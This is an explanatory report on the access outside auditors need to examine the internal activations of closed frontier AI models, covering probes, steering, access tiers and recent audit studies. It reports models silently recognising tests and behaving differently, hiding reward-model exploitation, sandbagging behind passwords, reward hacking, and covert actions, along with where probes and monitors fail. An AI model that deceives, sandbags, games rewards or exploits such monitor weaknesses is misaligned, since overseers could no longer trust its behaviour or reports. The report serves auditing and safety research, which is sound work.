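# What access outside auditors need to test the internal activations of closed frontier AI models

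## Activations, closed models and outside auditors

An AI audit is a structured examination of a model or its developer to establish what risks the model poses and whether the developer's claims about it are true. Most audits of language models consist of sending prompts to the model and studying its replies. Some tests also use the model's activations, the numbers it computes while turning a prompt into a reply. Researchers can run these tests freely on a model whose weights anyone can download. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and everyone else has to use an interface the developer controls, which normally returns little besides text. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini are all closed. They are also the strongest models available to the public, so outsiders need the developers' help to examine the activations of the models that most need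 this testing.

### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text in a stack of layers. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each of these five short words would probably be one token, but longer words may be split. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) gives the example of "computation", which a model may handle as "com", "put" and "ation". The model then replaces each token with a list of numbers from a fixed table, and these lists pass through the layers.

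Each layer does two things. An attention step mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's list, so that the list at "is" comes to carry something about "France" and "capital". A second step transforms each list on its own. The layer adds both results to what it received and passes on the sum. For one token, with hₗ standing for its list after layer l, aₗ for the attention result and mₗ for the result of the second step:

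hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

The list hₗ is the token's activation at layer l. (Engineers also call this running sum the residual stream, and some use "activation" for the intermediate results inside a layer as well.) After the last layer the model turns the final activation at "is" into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

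where zᵢ is the score of token i. "Paris" should come out far ahead. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and the whole process repeats for the next one.

Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, has 80 layers, and each layer produces an activation of 8,192 numbers for each token. A 500-token reply produces roughly 330 million numbers, and nobody keeps them in ordinary use.

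Weights are the learned numbers that define the model, which are the entries of the table and of all the matrices that the layers use. Llama 3.3 70B has about 70 billion of them. Unlike activations, which change with every word, weights stay the same from one prompt to the next. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's filters for as long as they like. For each weight, the gradient of a chosen measure of error gives how much that error would change if the weight moved slightly. Training uses gradients to update the weights, but an auditor can compute them without changing the weights. An auditor can also compute gradients for the prompt instead of the weights, to find which changes of wording would push the model towards a forbidden reply.

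### Reading activations and writing them

Bucknall and Trager distinguish "inspecting" a model's internals from "modifying" them, and nearly everything an auditor does with activations is one or the other.

The most common way to read activations is with a probe, a small classifier trained on them to detect one property. To build a probe for lie detection, the auditor collects replies already labelled honest or dishonest, runs each through the model, saves the activations at some layer, and fits a classifier that separates the two groups. The simplest probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, using learned weights, and a high total means the reply is probably a lie. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, used a somewhat more complex version on four open models. They replayed each conversation through the model that had produced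 it, averaged the activations over the tokens of the reply, compressed the average to 256 numbers, and trained a small neural network on the result. The labels matter because a probe learns whatever separates the two groups of examples, which may or may not be lying in general. In their training data, a reply counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise judged correctly.

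A probe can only find what its maker decided to look for. A natural language autoencoder is designed to let an auditor examine an activation without choosing a question beforehand. It consists of two models trained together. The first describes an activation in ordinary words, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards a close match between the original and rebuilt activations, so the description has to carry real information about the original. But because the training score measures only this match, a description can score well and still get details wrong.

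Writing means changing activations while the model runs, usually by steering. The auditor first finds a direction v for some concept, often by taking the average activation on prompts that involve the concept and subtracting the average on prompts that do not. During a new run, the software replaces the activation h at a chosen layer with h + αv, where a positive α strengthens the concept and a negative α weakens it. The later layers compute from the altered activation, and the auditor compares the model's behaviour with and without the change. If the behaviour shifts, the alteration caused it. Reading activations cannot show causation in this way, because a probe may pick up information that has no effect on the reply. Steering also requires access to the computation as it happens, whereas a probe can work on saved activations sent to the auditor afterwards.

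### Degrees of access

The standard terms for auditors' access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) applied them to AI and added two of its own, "de facto white-box" and "outside-the-box".

| Access | What the auditor gets | Tests it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Prompts in, replies out, sometimes with the chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before its answer) | Test sets, hand-written attacks, automated attacks that need only the replies |
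| Grey-box | Some internal signals, such as token probabilities or selected activations | Attacks guided by the probabilities; probes, if activations are among the signals |
| De facto white-box | Any computation on the internals, run indirectly, with no means of copying the weights | Attacks that use gradients, probes, steering, fine-tuning (further training of the model) |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients in full | All of the above, on a copy the auditor could keep |
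| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, internal test results, staff | Checks on the developer's methods and data; better-aimed tests of every other kind |

The line between grey-box and white-box access is unclear. Casper and colleagues define grey-box access so that it can include inner activations, but their summary of techniques lists interpretability work only under the white-box tiers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also counts hidden activations as grey-box, while Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) classes them as white-box. A developer and an auditor could therefore agree on "grey-box access" and mean different things by it. Goyal and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing access into levels, starting with the reply alone, then the probabilities,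 then the layer nearest the output, and so on inwards. These levels are more precise, but they cover only read access.

Outside-the-box access matters for testing activations because an auditor who does not know how the developer trained the model, or what its staff have already found, will have trouble choosing what to probe for. Documents may not be enough. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that a million documents can leave an auditor as stuck as having none, and that auditors first need access to people.

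### Who the auditors are

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) classifies auditors by their relationship to the organisation they audit. An internal auditor is part of the organisation. An external auditor is an independent party hired by the organisation. A third-party auditor is neither part of the organisation nor hired by it, and may be a regulator, a journalist or a non-profit. Evaluators of frontier models often fall between the last two categories, as independent bodies that no regulator has appointed and that work on terms the developer has agreed to.

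There are few outside auditors. METR and Transluce are non-profits that evaluate frontier models. Apollo Research specialises in detecting deception by AI systems. Goodfire is a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists all four as pilot assessors. Government institutes include the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute. Academics develop many of the methods, mostly on open models, because they can access those models' internals.

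An internal safety team can read activations on the company's own machines, test a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training), look up the training data and ask the engineers who built the model. Outside auditors get only the access the developer chooses to give. METR (2026) reported that, for its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it received the final model and a "railfree" version through an interface, the raw chain of thought, a technical set-up guide and answers to a questionnaire. METR did not list activations among the access it received. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. Outside auditors may also have little time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

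*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes outside audits as generally governed by bespoke contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees and which leave developers considerable room to influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Outside evaluators have the advantage of having no product to ship, and Anthropic asks in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that they hold no equity in the company they evaluate. But an evaluator without legal rights of access still depends on the developer's goodwill for its next engagement, which puts it under a different kind of pressure.

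### The dispute, and how it has moved

Auditors argue that testing outputs misses what a model conceals. They mainly cite evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Apollo Research argues that a model able to deceive and to recognize a test could behave well throughout an evaluation and differently in use. Reading the chain of thought helps only when the model writes down its suspicion. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out that asking a model whether something looks like a test is itself a strong hint that it is one. Probing the activations avoids this problem because it doesn't require asking the model anything. Casper and colleagues add an older concern that applies even to less capable models. A developer who knows the test questions can patch the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

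Developers fear losing trade secrets and, at worst, the model's weights. Anthropic says that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Charnock and colleagues, who favour wider access, note that evaluators can work out parts of a model's architecture from the probabilities it returns, that those with access to safety filters learn where the filters fail, and that an evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. They think leaks are unlikely and that safeguards borrowed from other industries can probably contain them. How much a given set of activations would reveal would have to be measured.

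Cen and Alur hold that every auditor should have at least black-box access, and that full access to everything behind a model is often unnecessary. Black-box tests expose no proprietary code or data, still work when the developer changes how it builds the system, cost less, and can run before release. They also record what the system actually did, whereas a probe's result is an inference about what some numbers inside the model mean. That last point still stands, but it relies on the assumption that behaviour under test is representative of behaviour in use, which has weakened since 2024. If a model can tell testing from use, black-box results show how it behaved in the test but provide little evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Cen and Alur do acknowledge that black-box audits have blind spots and sometimes need grey-box information to fill them.

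Structured access began as an attempt to give both developers and outside users most of what they want. Toby Shevlane defined it in 2022 as "a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user", arranged so that the user can neither do harm with the system nor reproduce it. Bucknall and Trager applied the idea to research. They catalogued the kinds of access that published studies had used, interviewed AI researchers, and proposed a "research API", a special interface for trusted outsiders. Its core features were better information about the model, output scores, stable versions, fine-tuning and families of related models. They did not include access to activations. Most evaluations at the time needed only the model's replies, and the interviewees thought interpretability was promising but young, and disagreed about whether it would mature. Bucknall and Trager warned that access to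 internals might become essential if it did.

A few months later, Casper and colleagues made the stronger claim that black-box access plus limited documentation, such as model cards, is not enough for a rigorous audit. They wrote that, as of January 2024, the publicly known voluntary outside audits had relied on this level of access. They also answered the security objection with three kinds of safeguard: interfaces that let auditors compute on the internals without copying them, secure rooms, and legal duties like those that bind auditors in other fields.

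By 2026 much of the debate had shifted from whether outsiders should see inside closed models to how, how far and on what terms. Brundage and colleagues tie the depth of access to how much confidence an audit is meant to provide. They define four levels and consider the top two not yet feasible. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have, in equivalent form, whatever a developer's internal evaluators relied on, unless the developer can show that the outside evaluators do not need it. Anthropic said in October that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. OpenAI announced its pilots in November. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described their terms as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

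Cen, who in 2024 had argued for black-box access as the minimum, tried to quantify the effects of access with Goyal and Ho in the November 2026 study. They measured how well an audit performs as the auditor gains access to more layers, queries and computing power, and examined when more of one can make up for less of another. These comparisons required every level of access, so the researchers used small classifiers they had trained themselves and open language models. Anyone who uses their figures to negotiate access to a closed frontier model is assuming that the figures also apply to that model.

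## Deciding whether an audit question needs activations

Most developers would rather not give auditors access to activations, so it is worth first checking whether outputs or written reasoning would answer the question as well. The evidence is recent, and the answer varies by audit question. The most direct measurements come from Goyal and colleagues, who varied an auditor's access, data and computing power together on three tasks. Most other studies compare a few tools at a fixed budget, usually on models that researchers have trained to misbehave.

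### Three tasks under one design

For each task, Goyal and colleagues trained a small neural network to do the auditor's job and varied its access, data and compute. Access ranged from the output alone, through the raw scores, to the internal layers. Data was the number of queries or, for language models, the number of labelled transcripts. Compute was the number of parameters in the auditor's network. They ran every combination 64 times with different random seeds.

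One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people:

Δ = | E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0] |

Here f(x) is the prediction for input x, A is the group, and E is the average. The models were 1,650 small classifiers, trained so that their gaps varied widely. With a reasonably large auditing network, raising the number of queries the auditor could make from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Enlarging the network cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and giving the auditor access to the model's layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

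Sampling error explains most of this. If an auditor only compares the average yes-or-no predictions for two groups, using n queries split evenly between them, the standard error of the difference is at most 1/√n, which is 0.5 with four queries and 0.1 with a hundred. Looking at more layers for the same few queries does little to reduce it. The same reasoning should apply to other rates, such as how often a model refuses a request or writes faulty code, provided that the model behaves in the test as it does in use.

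In the manipulation task, the auditor sends a query, and the developer may secretly return the model's response to a different input, chosen to flip the prediction while keeping the score about as confident as before. Goyal and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen manipulated response above a randomly chosen honest one (0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect). With access only to predictions, the auditor stayed at about 0.50 however much data or compute it had, because a yes-or-no answer alone doesn't reveal which input produced it.

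Averaged over all query budgets, the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first hidden layer 0.05. The total was roughly 0.69, which is still weak detection, though auditors with more queries did better. The first hidden layer probably helps because it is closest to the input and retains details that later layers discard. The simulated developer swapped the input but reported the model's true internals for the swapped input. The experiment did not include a developer who invents matching activations, which would be harder to catch.

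The third task was lie detection on four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Averaged across the models, the AUROC was:

| | No hidden layer | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 labelled transcripts | about 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 labelled transcripts | 0.90 | 0.98 |

The detector did slightly better with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer than with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, which added 0.13 on average, while each further layer added 0.01 or less. The benefit varied widely between models. The detector scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral from the reply text alone, and full access raised those scores by 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. On Mistral, deeper layers also kept improving the score, and extra data could make up for missing layers. An access requirement based on one model may therefore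 be wrong for another.

Two features of the design limit what we can conclude from these numbers. The lie probes used only a compressed average of the activations across each reply. Averaging mostly removes the signal of a lie that shows up at only one or two tokens, so the finding that deeper layers add little may hold only for probes of this kind. The detector without hidden layers was also crude: it used a compressed count of the tokens in the query and reply, without word order, plus a short summary of the token probabilities at the next level of access. A capable language model given the same transcript might have done considerably better, in which case the advantage of activations over text is smaller than 0.13.

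### Lies of an unfamiliar kind

All the scores in the table come from tests on the kind of lie used in training, where a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) told the model to deceive. Goyal and colleagues then tried the same probes, without retraining, on other kinds of lie. In one, the model denies knowing something when a user states a harmful purpose. In another, it answers differently under pressure than in neutral conditions. In a third, it claims the opposite of its established description of itself. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on these other kinds.

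The drop was uneven. Llama's probe lost 0.18 on the false self-descriptions, which can also involve an instruction to lie, but scored only 0.49 on the answers changed under pressure, which is no better than chance. Mistral's probe scored 0.47 on those answers. Beyond about 560 transcripts, more training data usually made the transfer slightly worse. On the changed answers, a detector that saw only the reply and its token probabilities did better than one that also saw hidden layers. The most likely explanation is that the probes had partly learned to recognise an instruction to lie, and extra access gave them more ways to do so.

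*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes the same weakness in other detectors, which often fail when researchers apply them to a different type of lie, particularly when nothing in the transcript reveals it. Auditors would most want activations for detecting those lies. An auditor who already has examples of a type of lie can expect about 0.98, but one looking for an uncatalogued type should expect something closer to 0.67, and perhaps no better than chance.

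Auditors can also do more with output access than read replies. *Beyond Liars' Bench* cites earlier work that detected deception by asking the model unrelated follow-up questions and studying its answers. Goyal and colleagues cite a comparison by Parrack and colleagues in which deception probes only weakly outperformed black-box detectors.

### Tests that the model recognises but does not mention

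The best evidence from frontier models concerns evaluation awareness, and nearly all of it comes from Anthropic's own staff. The figures auditors cite most are 6.5% and 0.8%, which Apollo Research uses to argue that Claude Mythos Preview silently recognised tests far more often than it said it was being tested. Both figures are for turns in simulated conversations that Anthropic ran to see whether the model would misbehave. Anthropic reported the results in the model's system card, its published account of the testing.

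The staff first removed transcripts in which the scenario mentioned testing. They then used the first half of a natural language autoencoder to describe in words the activation at the colon after "Assistant", where the model's turn begins. One grader checked each description for signs that the model treated the conversation as a test, and another checked the model's written reasoning and reply. Anthropic found no test awareness in either the descriptions or the written text in 83.0% of turns, and some awareness in 7.6%. The remaining 9.4% were too ambiguous to classify.

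The card's chart breaks down the 7.6%, though its text does not. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of third-party notes on the card, reports that 6.5% of turns showed awareness only in the activations, 0.8% only in the model's text, and 0.3% in both. Awareness therefore appeared in the activations in 6.8% of turns and in the model's text in 1.1%, a ratio of about six to one, compared with eight to one from the usual pair of figures. The activation method also missed most of the turns in which the model openly wrote about being tested (0.8% out of 1.1%).

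For comparison, Anthropic applied the method to 465 transcripts of real work in Claude Code, its programming tool. Seven of about 2,700 turns (0.3%) showed unspoken awareness. This suggests that false alarms are rare in routine programming, but the simulated conversations involved shutdown threats and dangerous requests, and Anthropic warns that false alarms could be more common in real conversations with high stakes. A second method, a probe trained on prompts with and without a statement that the situation was a test, was noisy and agreed only weakly with the descriptions. The rate also depends on the unit counted, and 28.7% of the separate simulated conversations contained some unspoken awareness.

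The other well-known figure, 16%, is for an older model and uses a different unit. It comes from Anthropic's post *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) and refers to a test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 takes destructive actions while programming. The post also gives 26% for problems in SWE-bench Verified, a public programming benchmark, and less than 1% for real conversations on claude.ai. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) explain the counting in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They generated descriptions for 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any description referred to an evaluation.

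A rule like this magnifies small error rates. If one description in a thousand were a false alarm, and the errors were independent, the share of transcripts flagged by mistake would be

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5%

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues flagged 2 of 50 real Claude Code transcripts for test awareness, both of them conversations about designing evaluations, and took that 4% as an approximate noise floor. Measured awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of their 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its text. To check the measure, they steered the model towards and away from test awareness, and the measure rose and fell accordingly. It fell or stayed level when they rewrote test prompts to sound more realistic.

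The researchers do not claim that the percentages are calibrated. In a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, the descriptions showed less awareness than the model's own writing, because they covered only 50 tokens of a response several thousand tokens long and usually missed the passage where the model voiced its suspicion. Even descriptions of tokens near that passage did not mention the suspicion. The grader also counted descriptions that only named a benchmark's format, although a model can recognise a famous set of programming problems without suspecting a safety test. These studies are good evidence that models sometimes recognise a test without saying so, and that counting written remarks understates how often this happens. An auditor can use the percentages to compare one test with another, but not as trustworthy absolute rates.

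### Whether the recognition changes behaviour

To find out whether a model that recognises a test would behave worse outside one, an auditor has to change whether the model recognises the test and observe its behaviour. Researchers have done this in two ways that need very different access.

When Apollo Research and OpenAI removed reasoning about being tested from the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a second comparison, they inserted such reasoning and the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Apollo Research cites this experiment in its case for white-box access, but the experiment did not use activations. It required the raw chain of thought and a way to make the model continue from an edited version, which is more than a public interface usually offers but much less than access to activations. However, an auditor cannot use this method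 to remove a suspicion that the model has not written down.

Anthropic used steering on an early version of Mythos Preview. It used pairs of contrasting prompts to derive three directions, for recognising tests, sensitivity to monitoring and behaving differently when observed. It suppressed each in turn and reran the behavioural tests, with unrelated directions as a control. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with users who wanted help with misuse. Deception scores rose a little, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Even with test recognition suppressed, the model misbehaved less often than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

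The effect on o3 looks much larger, but the two experiments used different models, tests and interventions, so the sizes of their effects can't be compared. A small effect is also useful, because it suggests that the model's good behaviour in ordinary tests did not depend heavily on recognising them. Editing the model's reasoning could not have shown this where the model writes nothing about suspecting a test.

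### Finding a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic asked four teams to find a model's concealed motive. The model had learned to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's replies during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the teams succeeded and that the fourth, which failed, had only an ordinary interface to the model. Goyal and colleagues associate success with access to the weights and training data.

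This game, which people often cite as proof that auditors need white-box access, also gave teams the training data, and the data may account for most of their success. It included invented documents about a supposed Oxford study of reward-model biases, so a team that searched the data well could read about the motive directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that success in earlier work on this task depended crucially on training data. One tool in that work was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into a list of recognisable features. Automated auditors succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same documents and failed with one that was not, so the tool may have served mainly as a complicated way of searching the data.

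To separate the two, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the same hidden motive. They replaced the human teams with an AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and varied its tools. To win, the agent had to show that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases, not just list odd habits such as putting chocolate in recipes. Anthropic reports that, without training data, agents won 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

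This is the clearest evidence that activations can reveal a motive that conversation and documents do not. However, the agents succeeded only about one time in seven, on a model built for the purpose. The autoencoder helped them connect the odd habits to a common cause, but did not help them find significantly more of those habits. An autoencoder trained on a layer just before the middle of the model produced descriptions that mentioned reward models, but one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through did not. When the agent could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented study, searching worked well and the autoencoder added nothing. An auditor who can get a developer's training data may do better to ask for that first, though in practice the revealing documents may be rare or nonexistent.

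### White-box against black-box tools

Results from a single hidden motive are a narrow basis for choosing tools. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and hostility to AI regulation. They instilled each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the model not to confess, using a milder or stricter method. An automated investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each additional tool, using one such tool at a time and making up to ten guesses per attempt.

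With ordinary chat alone, the investigator found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The three best tools were all black-box, and in each a second model wrote a wide range of prompts:

| Tool | What it does | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion | Has the model continue raw text, without the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling | Has the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | Supplies the opening words of the model's reply | 51.6% |

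None of these is possible through a plain chat window, so "black-box" here still means something the auditor would have to request.

The white-box tools did worse. On the easiest models, those trained on documents and by the milder method, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had undergone the stricter training, they did slightly worse than ordinary chat. Steering towards honesty cut success to 22.3%, because steered models often confessed to misconduct they did not engage in and the investigator followed the false leads. There were exceptions, such as one model hostile to AI regulation. The investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations in words. But prefilling and text completion with varied prompts each succeeded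 in 15.

This result counts against activation tools, but it has limits. Often the tool produced the right evidence and the investigator failed to use it. For example, on a model that cheats by hard-coding the answers to programming tests, the sparse autoencoder listed features about competitive programming, but the investigator then asked generic questions about puzzles. A stronger investigator might have understood the evidence. The benchmark also did not include natural language autoencoders, which came out three months later. And the advantage of black-box tools nearly disappeared on the hardest models, which were trained on conversations with the stricter method. On those models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. If real concealment is like theirs, neither black-box nor activation tools help much yet.

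### Hidden ability

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, and an auditor who misses it will underestimate what a model can do. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team at the UK's AI Security Institute and its partners prepare five models for another team to audit. Two of the models underperformed unless the prompt contained a kind of password. The other three were harmless, though two of them had distracting habits, such as piling up double negatives. The second team had to identify which models were sandbagging.

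The second team spent 160 hours and could use transcript analysis, prompting and probes. It classified one of the five models correctly. The team said it was confident that only the model called Cedar was fit for release, but Cedar was sandbagging by imitating a much smaller model so closely that its mistakes looked natural.

The probes had scored Cedar high across many tests, and no other model showed such a consistent rise. The team did not rely on the probes because it could not establish that they were measuring deception, and the double negatives also triggered them. Taylor and colleagues judged the probes significantly more effective than the black-box methods, so activation access had value in this game, but the auditors could not turn it into a finding. Better controls might have helped. One harmless model looked suspicious only because the team compared its scores with too few ordinary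 conversations.

Access to fine-tuning helped more. In a second phase, the team trained the models on a single correct answer to a test question. Cedar's scores jumped and the team identified it, bringing the total to two correct out of five. Later analysis showed that the same method would have exposed the other sandbagger, whose score rose by 35 percentage points. But the method also raised one harmless model's score on science questions by 10 points, so an improvement does not prove sandbagging. Even when a model is not sandbagging, an improvement reveals ability that the original test missed, which is often what matters when judging danger. The developer must train a copy of the model on the auditor's example, but the auditor does not need to see any activations. However, models with an artificial password may be easier to unlock than a model that learned to sandbag in some other way.

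### Volume

Activations can also be useful when text would eventually give the same answer. Reward hacking means satisfying the measure of success without doing the task, for example by finding the hidden tests and writing code that passes only those. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) examines three strong open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max. Across three benchmarks for AI agents, between 50% and 96% of runs involved reward hacking, broadly defined to include copying a remembered solution after being told to solve the problem independently.

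The researchers took the difference in average activations between simple synthetic code examples and found a direction associated with cheating and gaming a measure. According to Goodfire, probes for this signal caught cases that a language model reading the chain of thought missed, and they worked well beyond their training data. The lie probes above generalised less well, perhaps because reward hacking varies less from case to case than lying does. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result.

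Its argument about cost doesn't depend on that result. A probe is a small calculation on activations the model produces anyway, while a second language model has to read every transcript. Auditors can usually afford to run a second model on a few thousand conversations for a one-off audit, but may not be able to afford it for continuous monitoring of agents that produce millions of transcripts.

### Sorting the question

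An auditor can decide whether a question needs activations by imagining two models, one with the suspected property and one without, and asking where they would first differ. If their outputs would differ on prompts the auditor can send, outputs are enough and the auditor should negotiate for more queries. If their outputs could match but their written reasoning would differ, the auditor needs the raw chain of thought, and the ability to edit it to test whether the reasoning affects the output. The question needs activations only if both the outputs and the reasoning could look the same. The auditor then also needs labelled examples of the property, or a situation in which it should be stronger or weaker, to interpret the activations.

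| Question | Start with | Move to activations if |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the model fail, refuse or treat groups differently? | Outputs, with enough queries | There is reason to think it behaves differently under test |
| Does it have a concealed habit or motive? | Outputs, using prefilling and text completion; training data if available | Those turn up habits but no explanation, or nothing at all |
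| Is it hiding ability? | Outputs after fine-tuning on a worked example | The developer refuses fine-tuning, or harmless models improve as much |
| Does it behave worse when it does not suspect a test? | The chain of thought, with mentions of testing removed | It writes nothing about testing |
| Does it recognise tests that it never mentions? | Activations | |
| Is this reply a lie, when the transcript offers no way to tell? | Activations, with examples of the same kind of lie | |
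| Did the developer return the model's real response to this query? | Raw scores, then activations | |

Before asking a developer for access, an auditor can try the question on an open model, as Goyal and colleagues did with lie detection. The auditor trains the property into the model, runs the best available test on its outputs, adds the chain of thought, then adds the activations from one layer, and records how much detection improves at each step. The trial should include at least one variety of the property that the detector was not trained on, because the lie probes looked nearly perfect until they were tested on a new kind of lie.

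## Writing the access request for each kind of test

Once an auditor has shown that a question requires activations, the developer needs to know exactly what to provide. "Access to activations" is too vague, since it could mean one number per reply or several terabytes of data. For the request to be usable, the auditor needs to specify the test, the layers and tokens it covers, the amount of text, anything else the test depends on, and the form in which results leave the developer's systems.

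The table below gives the access request for each of seven tests. The figures for training a probe follow Goyal and colleagues and assume 500 tokens per reply. The other token counts are rough estimates for planning.

| Test | Read or write | Layers and tokens | Tokens to process | What else the test needs | What has to reach the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applying a ready-made probe | Read | The probe's own layer; reply tokens | The replies under test, plus about 100,000 to check the probe | Labels for the check; the checkpoint that the probe's training data came from | One score per token or per reply |
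| Training a probe | Read | Every layer for a small sample, then one or two; reply tokens | 50,000 to 1.5 million | Labels; a way to replay saved transcripts | Scores, if the developer runs the training code |
| Training an autoencoder | Read | One middle-to-late layer; tokens from varied text | A million or more | For a natural language autoencoder, fine-tuning of two copies of the model | Descriptions, if the developer trains it; otherwise raw activations |
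| Steering | Write, and read to find the direction | One or a few layers; one token or all of them | About 20,000 to find the direction, then the whole behavioural test at each strength | Chain of thought; reduced safeguards if filters would block replies | Replies and chain of thought |
| Swapping activations between runs | Read and write | Every layer and token of a short prompt, one at a time | About 250,000 for a pair of 50-token prompts | Output probabilities; the tokenizer | One number per swap |
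| Gradient analysis | Read | One layer, or the prompt tokens | One pass per prompt, or hundreds for an attack | Gradients; reduced safeguards for an attack | Scores, or a ranked list of changes to the prompt |
| Comparing checkpoints | Read | The same layer and tokens in each checkpoint | The same text through every checkpoint, perhaps 500,000 tokens each | Earlier checkpoints; chain of thought; training data to explain a change | Scores or descriptions for each checkpoint |

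Auditors can run all of these tests without receiving raw activations if the developer runs their code and returns the results. They then have to trust the developer's computation and send new code for each new idea they want to test.

### How much data each form involves

Take an illustrative model with 100 layers, activations of 16,384 numbers and 2 bytes per number. One token's activation at one layer takes

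16,384 × 2 = 32,768 bytes

or about 33 kB, and its activations at all 100 layers take about 3.3 MB. For a million tokens, here in the form of 2,000 replies of 500 tokens, the totals are:

| What the auditor receives | Size |
|---|---|
| All layers, every token | 3.3 TB |
| One layer, every token | 33 GB |
| One layer, averaged over each reply | 66 MB |
| The same averages, compressed to 256 numbers | 1 MB |
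| One 4-byte probe score per token | 4 MB |

Goyal and colleagues' lie probes used the compressed averages, which are about 32,000 times smaller than the full record of one layer. An auditor who expects a signal at only one or two tokens should ask for the activations at every token of a few replies instead of the average of many, because averaging would hide the signal. File size is only a rough guide to how much a file reveals, which depends on what its numbers encode.

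If every prompt starts with the same system prompt, the developer also needs to compute and send the activations for that shared opening only once, with no loss of information. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that an activation depends only on its own token and the tokens before it. The activations for the shared opening are therefore identical each time. This matters for commercial products, whose system prompts can be longer than the conversation under test.

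### Probes

A probe works at one layer, and an auditor should assume that it works only on the checkpoint that supplied its training data. The simplest kind has one weight for each number in the activation, so for the illustrative model it fits in a file of about 65 kB. The auditor can send that file to the developer, who runs the probe alongside the model and returns the scores. If the probe belongs to the developer, the auditor should ask how the developer's staff labelled the training examples, and should have them run the probe on a few hundred replies that the auditor has labelled. Without that check, nobody outside the company knows how high a score must be to be meaningful.

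Training a new probe takes more preparation. For each model, Goyal and colleagues had about 450 true-or-false statements, with 6 to 12 transcripts per statement, and they put all the transcripts about a given statement in either the training data or the test data. Their 3,000 training transcripts therefore covered only about 315 statements, few enough for an auditor to write. To label the transcripts, they also had to control the system prompt and run extra queries to establish how the model normally answered.

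The request should say that the developer's software must accept a complete transcript, including the model's side, and return results for that exact text, because an interface that can only generate new replies cannot replay these transcripts.

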